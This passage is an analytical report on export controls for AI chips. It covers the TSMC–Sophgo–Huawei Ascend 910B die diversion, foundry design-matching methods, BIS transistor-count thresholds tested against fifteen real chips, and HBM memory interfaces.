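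A foundry can make a looser comparison by setting aside exact shapes and comparing floor plans, meaning the number, size and relative positions of the large blocks. Rewiring a chip usually leaves its floor plan unchanged. If a design repeats a block of arithmetic units and memory 32 times, the next version will probably have 32 recognizable blocks too. But many unrelated chips also consist of a grid of identical blocks with memory interfaces around the edge, so a similar floor plan is weak evidence unless something about it is unusual.

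### Comparing circuits

Most geometric methods fail when the process node changes. Each node has its own cell library and its own rules for the widths and spacing of shapes, so a designer who moves a chip from 7 nm to 5 nm has to redraw almost everything. But the circuit itself can stay the same. A 16-bit multiplier performs the same function on either node, even if the design software builds it from different gates.

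Research on design theft has produced a way to compare circuits at this level. Companies that license out designs often embed a hidden watermark to prove ownership. *GNN4IP* (2021) proposes measuring the similarity of the circuits instead. A thief then has no watermark to remove, because the circuit's own structure identifies it. A foundry looking for a listed company's design has nearly the same task.

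*Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* explains the steps. The program converts each circuit into a graph, and a neural network reduces the graph to a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until similar designs have similar lists. For two designs with lists z₁ and z₂, the program calculates:

similarity = (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| × |z₂|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The program reports a copy if the score is above a fixed threshold.

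GNN4IP works on the designer's source description or a netlist of gates. A foundry has neither, so it would first have to extract a netlist from the layout. It would also have to compare the chips block by block, since a single score for the whole die could miss a reused block if much of the other circuitry is new.

False alarms would limit how low the foundry could set the threshold. Suppose it has 500 designs on file from listed companies, receives 2,000 new ones a year, and uses a program that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 1,000. Comparing every new design with every one on file would produce about 1,000 false matches a year to investigate. A sensible system would therefore run quick geometric checks on every new file and save circuit comparison for those that look suspicious, such as a large die with a big array of multipliers from a customer the foundry barely knows.

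All of these methods need an earlier design on file, so the foundry has nothing to match if a listed company has always used another foundry or has designed something new. The foundry's library also becomes outdated, because listed companies subject to the strictest rules can no longer openly send new designs. A match gives the foundry a reason to ask the customer where the design came from, but it can have an innocent explanation, such as a block that both companies licensed from the same supplier.

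### Huawei's earlier chips and Sophgo's orders

TSMC had an earlier Huawei AI chip to compare with Sophgo's design. It made the original Ascend 910 until 2020 on N7+, one of its 7 nm processes, according to Gülen (2025). The United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei in May and August 2020, and TSMC stated in its annual report for 2022 that it had stopped shipping to Huawei from 15 September 2020. Foundries keep design files for repeat orders, so TSMC probably still had those for the Ascend when BIS published its advice two years later.

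Huawei released a successor, the Ascend 910B, in 2022. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, placed the orders that later attracted attention. A Reuters report, carried by Republic World as *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* (2024), describes Sophgo as an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining equipment. A corporate registration database listed Micree Zhan, a co-founder of Bitmain, as a co-founder of Sophgo. A letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024.

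The connection with Huawei came to light when TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart and analyses them, opened a finished 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The 910B holds several dies under a metal lid. An analyst can mill off the lid of such a part and cut through one die to measure its layers. The layers' materials and thicknesses help identify the process, and photographs of the circuit can show which design it is. TechInsights (2025) confirms that the company analysed the 910B's package and die in 2024. The finding leaked to Bloomberg, which reported it on 22 October, before TechInsights had published anything (Bicheno, 2024, *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*).

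By then TSMC had acted. A source told Reuters on 22 October that TSMC had notified the US government about two weeks earlier, after learning of the teardown. A Taiwanese official said TSMC had also alerted Taiwan's authorities, begun a detailed investigation and halted shipments to a customer. On 26 October, two people familiar with the matter identified the customer as Sophgo and said it had ordered chips matching the one in the 910B.

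TSMC repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and said it was not aware of being under investigation. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of 7 nm or below that could run AI applications, according to *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe* (Freifeld, 2025). In January 2025 the United States put Sophgo on the Entity List. It also listed PowerAir, a Singapore company, after the South China Morning Post reported concerns that PowerAir might have helped divert TSMC's chips to Huawei, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

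### What the evidence establishes

TSMC has confirmed part of this account. In its annual report for 2024, it said it had told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October of that year that one type of customer's chip "might have been diverted" to a restricted company or built into such a company's product. TSMC did not name Sophgo or Huawei. The public evidence linking Sophgo's order to the 910B comes from Reuters' anonymous sources, although the US decision to list Sophgo suggests that officials believed them.

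The dies' route from Sophgo's order to Huawei's product is less certain. Reuters could not determine it in October 2024. Three days later, TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cited unnamed industry sources who believed Huawei had used companies such as Sophgo as proxies. The House Select Committee on China now states as fact that Sophgo was Huawei's front company and ordered the dies as though they were its own product.

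The design match makes that explanation much more likely than an ordinary resale. Huawei could have bought memory or power chips from a distributor without the original customer knowing. But this die did the main computation in a Huawei processor, so it had to fit Huawei's package and run Huawei's software. If Sophgo ordered exactly that die, it probably got the design from Huawei or was working with someone who had. It is not publicly known who arranged this or whether other companies took part. Sophgo is the only designer named in the reports on these dies, although many commentators write of "shell companies" in the plural.

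### How many dies, and how much money

Estimates of the quantity range from about 2 to 3 million dies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from the analysis company SemiAnalysis, gives a figure of more than 2.9 million (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025).

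The higher figure is more specific, but none of these sources has published order records. The estimates may not conflict, since 2.9 million is "more than 2 million."

The House Select Committee on China values the wafers at roughly $500 million, but it cites SemiAnalysis, so this is not an independent confirmation. SemiAnalysis's figures of $500 million and 2.9 million dies are at least consistent with each other. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives the area of the 910B die as 665 square millimetres, and about 80 dies of that size fit on a standard wafer. If 70% of them worked, 2.9 million good dies would need about 52,000 wafers. At $500 million in total, each wafer would have cost about $9,700, which is a believable price for 7 nm.

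Huawei kept the dies that had been delivered before the shipments stopped. Patel and colleagues describe them as a "die bank" that supported Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025, while the Chinese foundry SMIC was still learning to make the chip in quantity. The same die works in the 910B and the later 910C, which uses two, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs.

### The penalty

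Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. Its two sources based the figure on the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules. A $1 billion penalty is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate that the wafers were worth $500 million.

When TSMC published its annual report for 2025 in the spring of 2026, it had still announced no penalty and said only that it was continuing to cooperate with requests for information and documents. On 6 August 2026, the House Select Committee on China still referred to a "potential" $1 billion penalty. The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced a charge or a settlement since then.

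A settlement could be well below the maximum. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over more than $1.1 billion of shipments to Huawei, or about 27% of their value. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei, or 50% (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). The same percentages of $500 million would be about $136 million and $250 million. These cases are only a rough guide, because they involved different goods. US officials also said in early 2025, between the two settlements, that they planned to seek higher penalties.

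### What TSMC could have known before shipping

In its reports for 2024 and 2025, TSMC says that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished products. In the 2025 report, it adds that export controls often depend on features or performance that foundries "may not be able to verify independently". TSMC also acknowledges that it could be in violation if a customer's product turns out to need a licence that TSMC did not obtain.

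The first argument is right about the 910B itself. TSMC's dies could be found in a Huawei processor only after TSMC had shipped them. TSMC could have bought Huawei's products and taken them apart, as TechInsights did. This might have exposed the scheme sooner and prevented some of the later shipments, but it could not have stopped the first one.

TSMC also knew from the start that Sophgo was a Chinese company, that the die used a 7 nm process and that it was very large. Under the thresholds that took effect in November 2023, entry 3A090 covers a data-centre chip with 665 square millimetres of logic if its TPP is about 2,130 or more. The main control applies from about 3,940. Even without knowing the exact clock rate, TSMC could see that a die of this size could easily reach those levels if much of it consisted of multipliers.

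Heim made a similar argument, telling Reuters that because the design was for AI applications, TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to Huawei. If he is right, TSMC could have known to refuse the order without discovering Huawei's involvement. His argument depends on how much TSMC could infer about the design's purpose from the file, and on what Sophgo had told it. The House Select Committee on China says that before 2025 customers could lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports that under the November 2026 rule foundries can no longer rely on the performance a customer states.

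TSMC also knew how many wafers Sophgo was ordering. An order of tens of thousands of wafers for a single large AI chip should have led TSMC to ask who would buy all the chips, though a legitimate supplier to Chinese data centres might have ordered as many.

The comparison that BIS had recommended is harder to judge, and TSMC has not said publicly whether it compared Sophgo's files with Huawei's. The closest designs it could have had from Huawei dated from September 2020 or earlier, and the 910B came out in 2022. If Huawei's engineers had reused blocks from the original Ascend 910 and kept the same process, cell matching might have found them. If they had redrawn the chip, or if Sophgo's order was for a 7 nm process other than N7+, probably only the floor plan or the circuit graph would have shown a resemblance. Without the two layouts, nobody outside TSMC and Huawei can tell which of these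 applies. But limited visibility of the end user would not explain a failure to make the comparison, because TSMC would have had both files.

Commentators disagree about how much blame TSMC deserves. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says Huawei used shell companies to "trick" TSMC, while Patel and colleagues blame poor screening. In September 2025 they wrote that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies after the Sophgo case to get network switches made at TSMC, and that it had also had its data-centre processor made there on the more advanced 5 nm node. TSMC's annual reports mention only the one type of chip from 2024. If Patel and colleagues are right, a check for AI accelerators would not have caught either product, because the switches move data between chips and the processor is general-purpose. TSMC would have had to recognize Huawei's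 circuits or discover that the customer was acting for Huawei.

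## Die size and transistor count as a stand-in for performance

A foundry can identify a chip's process node and measure its die without help, but it depends on the customer to say how fast the chip will run. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its rules for foundries to rely on evidence they can gather themselves. Commenters on its earlier rules had repeatedly asked how to confirm that a chip was below the performance limits, and the bureau wanted "objective, bright-line rules" that would work even if the customer lied.

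Transistor count can stand in for performance. A designer can list a low clock rate in a datasheet and sell the chip to run faster, but cannot add transistors once the masks are made. A die with more transistors also has room for more multipliers, so the count gives some indication of performance. Figures for real chips can help show how closely the two are related.

### From a warning sign to a presumption

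BIS first used transistor count in October 2023, in a red flag for foundries. If a customer ordered a chip for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacked memory that sits beside the processor), the foundry had to treat it as probably needing a licence, whatever the customer said about its performance. The foundry then had to ask about the end use, end user and destination. If the answers did not settle whether the chip needed a licence, the foundry was supposed to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

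By January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the performance threshold. The red flag did not cover those chips, and a customer who knew the 50 billion figure could order a die just below it. The bureau did not name the chips, but the die TSMC made for Sophgo may have been one of them. Its transistor count is not public, but Nvidia's A100, made on a similar 7 nm process, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, Sophgo's 665-square-millimetre die would have had about 44 billion.

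The January 2025 rule lowered the number and also changed what it was for. Under the 2023 guidance, a high count was a reason to suspect a chip. Now BIS presumes that every logic chip from the 16/14 nm generation or later is a controlled data-centre chip, and a low count is one way to overcome that presumption. The foundry or an approved packaging company has to attest to the count for the finished package. The limits are:

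| Date of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No separate figure, so apparently below 30 billion |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake, since there is no obvious reason to raise a limit for one year, lower it for the next and then raise it again. The text also includes a paragraph that, read literally, requires foundries to presume a chip is controlled if its transistor count is *below* 30 billion. The bureau clearly meant the opposite, which is how its own explanation describes the rule.

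Law firms also disagree about the main condition. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025) follows the published wording, in which a transistor count below 30 billion is enough by itself. Wilson Sonsini's summary splits the sentence into two facts and says the foundry must attest to both. The first is that the package either has fewer than 30 billion transistors or contains no HBM, so a count below 30 billion would establish only one of the two. BIS's explanation supports ArentFox Schiff's reading.

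The basic limit was still 30 billion transistors in November 2026, according to the South Korean trade newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor test, and a rule that month closed it to designers in China and several other countries.

### Two ways to count

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives foundries and packaging companies a choice of two methods. The first needs only the node and a ruler:

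approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process node × area of the die

A 400-square-millimetre die has an approximated transistor count of 36.4 billion at 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a typical published figure for TSMC's 7 nm process. If the package holds several logic dies, the foundry adds their counts. It leaves out memory dies and logic dies made with older, planar transistors.

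The second method is for what the bureau calls "edge cases". The foundry counts the transistors by running standard verification tools on the design file. Researchers got a list of transistors as a by-product when they used a dummy netlist to recover circuits from layouts. The software only has to recognize transistors in the foundry's process, not work out what they do. A count is therefore much less intrusive than a search for multipliers, so a customer has less reason to object.

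The two methods can give very different answers. The main chip in Microsoft's Xbox Series X games console has an area of 360 square millimetres on a 7 nm process. The first method gives it 32.8 billion transistors, which is over the limit, but Microsoft's figure is 15.3 billion. The bureau warned that the first method may give a number "significantly higher than the true transistor count", and reasoned that a foundry could therefore trust any result below the limit.

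That reasoning works only if the density in the formula really is a maximum. The bureau defines it as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated per square millimeter" on the node, but doesn't say what kind of circuit the foundry should assume. The industry has several answers. In 2017, Mark Bohr of Intel proposed a weighted average of two common cells:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop ÷ its area)

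The formula for transistor density is useful for comparing companies' processes, but its result depends on which version of the cells is used in the calculation. For TSMC's 7 nm process, the chip reference site WikiChip gives about 91 million transistors per square millimetre with the most compact cells and about 65 million with faster, larger ones. A die would therefore reach 30 billion transistors at about 330 square millimetres using the first figure, or about 460 using the second.

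Density estimates for other nodes also vary. TSMC's 5 nm process is estimated at about 138 million to 171 million transistors per square millimetre. Estimates for the 16 nm generation start at about 29 million, and TSMC's 12 nm process, an improved version of the same technology, is estimated at about 34 million. TSMC advertised its 3 nm process as having up to 1.7 times the logic density of 5 nm. Multiplying that by the higher 5 nm estimate gives 291 million, but later estimates are nearer 200 million. The iPhone 15 Pro's processor has an area of about 104 square millimetres and, according to Apple, 19 billion transistors. A density of 291 million would put its estimated transistor count just over the limit, while 200 million would put it far below.

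The transistor density of on-chip memory is much higher than any of these figures. On TSMC's 7 nm process, a six-transistor memory cell can occupy as little as 0.027 square micrometres, or 222 million transistors per square millimetre. On the 16 nm process, with a cell of about 0.07 square micrometres, the density is 86 million. A chip with a lot of memory can therefore have more transistors than the formula predicts. Groq, a US company that designs AI accelerators, reported 26.8 billion transistors for its first chip, a 725-square-millimetre die made on a 14 nm process, or 37 million per square millimetre. The first method would have given only 21 billion, at 29 million per square millimetre.

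The second method is also ambiguous, because there is more than one way to count the transistors in a design. Designers often draw a strong transistor as several narrow ones side by side, which counts as one in the circuit diagram and as several in the layout. Intel published two counts for its 2011 Sandy Bridge processor, 995 million from the circuit diagram and 1.16 billion from the layout, which is about 17% more. BIS specifies the design file, so a foundry would presumably use the layout count. Companies rarely say which count they publish. If Groq's 26.8 billion came from the circuit diagram, a layout count 17% higher would be over 31 billion.

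### A limit on area

For a given node, the density in the first method is a constant, so a limit on the approximated count is a limit on area. Dividing each limit by the density gives the size at which a single die reaches it:

| Node | Density assumed (millions per mm²) | 30 billion | 35 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
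| 5 nm | 138 | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |
| 3 nm | 200 | 150 mm² | 175 mm² | 200 mm² |

The die in the first row is larger than the 858 square millimetres that standard equipment can expose, so a foundry cannot print it. Fitting 30 billion transistors into that area requires a density of about 35 million per square millimetre, which is above the usual figures for TSMC's 16 nm and 12 nm processes. BIS presumes that chips from this generation are controlled, but the first method can overcome that presumption for any single die made on these processes, even one that fills the whole exposure field with multipliers.

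On newer nodes the area limit is much tighter, though it still lets some controlled chips through. Nvidia's H100, made on a version of TSMC's 5 nm technology, has a TPP of about 19 per square millimetre. A data-centre chip with that performance density would reach a TPP of 1,600, enough to come under the main control, with a die of about 82 square millimetres. Its approximated transistor count would reach 30 billion only at 217 square millimetres. A small die has to give a larger share of its area to memory interfaces and other connections, so it might not match the H100's density. But the gap between 82 and 217 square millimetres is wide enough that some controlled dies would still fall below the area limit.

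The gap is much narrower at 7 nm. The A100 has a TPP of about 6 per square millimetre. A smaller chip with the same TPP per square millimetre would come under the main control at about 265 square millimetres, compared with an area limit of 330. The limit of 30 billion transistors therefore fits the 7 nm generation reasonably well. It was a worse fit for the 5 nm generation, which was already in mass production when BIS chose the number.

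### Fifteen chips

The table below applies the 30-billion limit to fifteen real chips. The transistor counts, and the speeds used to calculate TPP, are mainly the designers' published figures. The areas of the Apple chips are analysts' measurements, and Google has given only an upper limit for the area of its TPU v4. The "Main control" column shows whether entry 3A090's stricter tier covers the chip as its designer sold or used it. A "miss" is a controlled chip that falls below the limit, and a "false alarm" is an uncontrolled chip that does not.

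| Chip | Node | Area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | HBM | TPP | Main control | Result of the 30-billion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm class | 814 | 80 | Yes | 15,800 | Yes | Correct |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 826 | 54.2 | Yes | 4,992 | Yes | Correct |
| Tesla D1 | 7 nm | 645 | 50 | No | 5,792 | Yes | Correct |
| Nvidia L4 | 5 nm class | 294 | 35.8 | No | 1,940 | Yes | Correct |
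| Groq's first chip | 14 nm | 725 | 26.8 | No | 6,000 | Yes | Miss |
| Google TPU v4 | 7 nm | Under 600 | 22 | Yes | 4,400 | Yes | Miss |
| Alibaba Hanguang 800 | 12 nm | 709 | 17 | No | 6,600 | Yes | Miss |
| Nvidia H20 | 5 nm class | 814 | 80 | Yes | 2,368 | No | False alarm |
| Graphcore GC200 | 7 nm | 823 | 59.4 | No | 4,000 | No (weaker tier) | False alarm |
| Apple M1 Max (laptop) | 5 nm | 430 | 57 | No | Under 1,000 | No | False alarm |
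| Nvidia RTX 4070 (games) | 5 nm class | 294 | 35.8 | No | 1,870 | No | False alarm |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 815 | 21.1 | Yes | 2,000 | No | Correct |
| Apple A17 Pro (phone) | 3 nm | 104 | 19 | No | Under 1,000 | No | Correct |
| Apple M1 (laptop) | 5 nm | 120 | 16 | No | Under 1,000 | No | Correct |
| Xbox Series X | 7 nm | 360 | 15.3 | No | 389 | No | Correct |

Transistor count correctly classifies eight of the fifteen chips, with three misses and four false alarms. The list deliberately includes hard cases, so these results don't give an error rate for the chips that foundries make. A random sample would be mostly small chips with a TPP in the hundreds or less, and the count would correctly clear nearly all of them. The hard cases matter more here, though, because a company trying to get a restricted chip made would choose a design that resembles them.

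The misses contradict the Bureau of Industry and Security's view that a package below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. Groq's chip can perform 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 6,000, more than the A100's. The Hanguang 800, which the Chinese company Alibaba announced in 2019, has an even higher TPP with 17 billion transistors. Google's chip falls below the main threshold of 4,800, but the main control still covers it because its TPP of at least 7.3 per square millimetre meets the density threshold.

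The count would not have decided most of these cases. Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Tesla are all on BIS's list of approved designers, so a foundry can accept their datasheets. Alibaba could not be on that list because its headquarters are in China. However, the January 2025 rule initially let a designer in China use the transistor test if the foundry or an approved company packaged the chip outside China. A new chip like the Hanguang 800 would have overcome the presumption this way until BIS closed the route in November 2026. It would still have legally needed a licence, since a low count doesn't change a chip's TPP. A foundry could hardly have claimed not to know the real chip's speed, because Alibaba advertised it, but a designer who kept the speed quiet would have been harder to catch.

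The false alarms have different causes. Apple's M1 Max is a laptop processor with little capacity for the arithmetic that TPP measures. The RTX 4070 is a graphics card for games, but Nvidia uses the same die in the L4, which it sells for data centres. No test of the silicon could tell the two apart, yet the L4 comes under the main control while the RTX 4070 is outside the entry altogether, because its TPP is below 4,800 and Nvidia doesn't market it for data centres.

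A false alarm also costs less than a miss, at least from the government's point of view. The designer can seek approval or the foundry can apply for a licence, although the delay may be serious for a small company with a product to launch. Different tests strike different balances between the two kinds of error, as the same fifteen chips show:

| Test | Controlled chips caught (of 7) | Other chips stopped (of 8) |
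|---|---|---|
| 2023 red flag: over 50 billion, with HBM | 2 | 1 |
| 30 billion, reported count | 4 | 4 |
| 30 billion, density times area | 5 | 5 |
| Limits from 2029, reported count | 3 | 3 |

The third row assumes that the area of Google's chip is close to the company's stated limit of 600 square millimetres. The first method would then estimate more than 50 billion transistors, over twice the real number, and flag the chip. A foundry that followed BIS's advice and used the design file would replace an overestimate that errs on the side of caution with an accurate count, and clear the chip. The same procedure would also clear the Xbox chip, which would benefit Xbox owners. The choice of method therefore affects which chips are cleared, even though BIS presents the second method as a refinement of the first.

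The limits that apply from 2029 would no longer cover the L4, which has 35.8 billion transistors and no HBM. The increases are probably meant to allow for ordinary processors, which gain transistors with every generation. Apple's basic laptop processor went from 16 billion transistors in 2020 to 28 billion in 2024, or roughly 15% growth a year. At that rate, it would pass 40 billion in 2027, when the limit is only 35 billion. Nvidia's H100 has more than twice as much TPP per transistor as its A100. The new limits may therefore be too low for laptop chips and too high for accelerators.

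### Why transistors and performance diverge

TPP per transistor varies widely between chips, so a single limit on transistor count can't cleanly separate restricted chips from the rest. Among the data-centre chips in the table, it ranges from about 30 TPP per billion transistors for Nvidia's H20 to about 390 for the Hanguang 800. At those rates, a chip with 30 billion transistors could have a TPP of anywhere from about 900 to 11,600.

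Memory explains part of the difference. The British company Graphcore put 900 megabytes of memory on the GC200 so that it would seldom have to fetch data from outside the chip. At eight bits per byte and six transistors per bit, that memory takes about 43 billion transistors, nearly three-quarters of the total, and none of them do arithmetic. Groq's chip has about 230 megabytes, which takes roughly 11 billion of its 26.8 billion transistors. Both designers used on-chip memory instead of HBM. A higher limit for packages without HBM favours such designs, whether or not their TPP is low.

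Control logic and other functions also take up die area. A laptop processor such as the M1 Max needs general-purpose cores, graphics, video circuits and much else. Groq's chip, by contrast, has more of its die available for arithmetic. Its software works out in advance when each piece of data will move, so the chip needs few of the circuits that other processors use to make such decisions while running.

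Multipliers for smaller numbers can deliver more TPP from the same number of AND gates. A straightforward 16-bit multiplier uses 256 AND gates, enough for four 8-bit multipliers, which together give twice the TPP at the same clock rate.

The two chips with the most TPP per transistor, from Alibaba and Groq, are both rated on their 8-bit arithmetic. Groq's can also perform 188 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 3,000. That is half its 8-bit figure, and BIS uses the higher of the two. AI developers have been moving to shorter numbers for years, so a limit set for chips that mainly use 16-bit numbers will tend to become looser as chip designers follow.

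Clock speed can move a chip across the threshold without changing its transistor count. Graphcore's GC200 runs at about 1.35 GHz and performs 250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,000. In 2022, Graphcore introduced the Bow, which has essentially the same processor bonded to a second piece of silicon that improves its power supply. This raised the clock to 1.85 GHz and the speed to about 350 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 5,600. The GC200 is in the weaker tier, while the Bow comes under the main control. A foundry that stopped the GC200 because of its 59.4 billion transistors would have misjudged that product, but it would have had reason to worry about a die that could cross the threshold at a higher clock speed. Groq's TPP of 6,000 is for a clock of 900 MHz. At 1.25 GHz, the company quoted about 1,000 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 8,000.

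Transistor count also includes disabled units. Large dies almost always have defects, so designers include spare blocks and switch off the faulty ones. An A100 die has 128 main processing blocks, of which Nvidia enables 108. The H20 is a more extreme case. Nvidia built it for the Chinese market from the same die as the H100, but limited it to about 15% of the H100's TPP, which put it just outside entry 3A090. The US government separately required licences for it in April 2025. The die's count of 80 billion transistors overstates the H20's performance as sold, but is a fair guide to what the silicon could do.

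A foundry could reduce several of these errors by combining the count with what it knows about the layout. If it subtracted the transistors in memory arrays, which its software can find easily, the GC200 would fall from 59.4 billion to about 16 billion and pass. But Groq's chip, which has a TPP of 6,000, would also fall to about 16 billion. Subtracting memory would remove false alarms without catching any of the misses. Catching those would require estimating the number of multipliers, which is the harder analysis that BIS was trying to avoid.

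### What the industry wanted to leave out

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, sent BIS comments on the January rule on 14 March 2025. Several of its requests were about which transistors and which chips foundries should have to count.

The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule gave no guidance on whether to count dummy transistors, and asked BIS to exclude them. Dummy transistors do nothing in the finished circuit and only help keep printing, etching and polishing uniform across the die. BIS does give some guidance in its technical note, where it tells foundries to include "both active and passive" transistors when they use the design file. But it doesn't define "passive", and the word could easily cover dummies.

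The request is reasonable and would change little. It would have no effect on the first method, which doesn't involve examining individual transistors. It could affect the second only for a chip near the limit. If 5% of the transistors on a die were dummies, leaving them out would reduce a count of 31.5 billion to just under 30 billion. A dishonest designer might label working transistors as dummies, but the design file contains the wiring, so the foundry's software can check whether a supposed dummy is connected to anything that could make it work. Spare processing blocks should still count, because a designer may be able to switch them on later.

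The association also wanted an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they were far below the level that worried BIS and unlikely to be useful for training AI. These chips already pass the transistor test. The exemption would spare the foundry the attestation and the accompanying requirement that the foundry or an approved company package the chip.

Every chip in the table has more than 10 billion transistors, but a chip with 10 billion could still be controlled. At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, it would have a TPP of nearly 2,000. It would need only about 100 square millimetres, so it would easily exceed the density threshold and come under the main control. At the Hanguang 800's ratio, its TPP would be about 3,900. These simple proportions ignore the connections that every chip needs, but the association's figure leaves no margin for that. On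 the same basis, the main control could apply from about 8 billion transistors at the H100's ratio and about 4 billion at the Hanguang 800's. An exemption for chips with fewer than 4 billion would be much safer and would still cover many small commercial chips.

The argument about training is stronger. A small chip without fast memory is a poor choice for training a large model, even if its TPP is high for its size. The danger is that somebody could combine many of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association proposed a narrower exemption to BIS that would exclude chips with HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a direct connection to other dies. This would be a better rule, preferably with the lower limit as well, because it deals with the easiest way to build a powerful package from small parts, and a foundry can look for the circuits these features require in the layout.

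The association also asked BIS to exempt dies made on multi-project wafers, or to accept the foundry's own statement that each has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Masks for an advanced chip are expensive, so foundries let several customers put their prototypes on the same wafer and share the cost. Each customer typically receives a few hundred dies. If BIS insisted on a limit, the association proposed 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per shared run for each end user. It made a similar request for test chips that a foundry sends out for packaging and then takes back, which carry little risk because no customer receives them.

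For the prototypes, the Semiconductor Industry Association gave two reasons: their small numbers, and the fact that nobody can change a die's transistor count after the foundry has cut it from the wafer. The second reason is weak, because a customer can put two finished dies in one package and double the package's count. The first is stronger, because even if all 600 dies had a TPP of 4,800, their total would be 2.88 million, about a quarter of what BIS now allows one data centre to provide to covered customers without a licence. That much computing power would be useful for developing software but not for training a leading model.

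The alternative limit of 10 wafers is much looser. A standard wafer holds about 80 dies the size of Sophgo's, or more than 600 dies of 100 square millimetres. A customer whose small design filled most of each wafer could receive several thousand dies. The proposed limits also apply to each run, so a customer could order more dies in the next one. An annual limit on dies, counted across all shared runs, would serve genuine prototypes just as well and be harder to abuse.

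## Memory interfaces and packaging

A transistor count doesn't show how quickly a die can exchange data with memory or with other dies. The circuits that handle this exchange take up large areas at the edges of an AI chip, and a foundry can recognize them more easily than multipliers. BIS's transistor rules already partly account for one of them, the interface for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Why AI chips need fast memory

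A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so one H100 serving one user could generate at most about 48 tokens a second. Its arithmetic circuits are fast enough for about 14,000, so they would be idle more than 99% of the time.

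Serving many users at once reduces the strain on the memory, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for all of them. Processing a user's prompt also strains the memory less, since the chip handles all the prompt's tokens together. *FengHuang* (2025), which proposes a new memory system for AI, compares the two stages for the language model Qwen3. Generating text takes roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation as processing the prompt. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory limits these chips more than arithmetic does. TPP measures only arithmetic, so the memory interface gives a foundry separate evidence of how well a chip would suit this work.

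HBM gets its speed from a very wide connection. A graphics memory chip has 32 data wires, while earlier HBM stacks have 1,024. HBM4, which the standards body JEDEC released in April 2025, has 2,048. According to JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire, each HBM4 wire carries up to 8 gigabits a second, for a total of about 2 terabytes a second per stack.

### What an HBM interface looks like

The interface to a memory stack has so many wires that it needs a lot of room on the processor die. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026), a study of where to put the memory's control circuits, assumes that the interface for one stack takes up 8 by 2.5 millimetres. It also considers a smaller HBM4 interface of 15 square millimetres. The interface has to be at the edge of the die, next to the memory, to keep the wires short. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026)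 lists eight stacks for a GPU with HBM4. Eight interfaces that each take up 8 millimetres of edge would need 64 millimetres, more than half the perimeter of the largest die that standard equipment can print, though designers can spread them over several dies.

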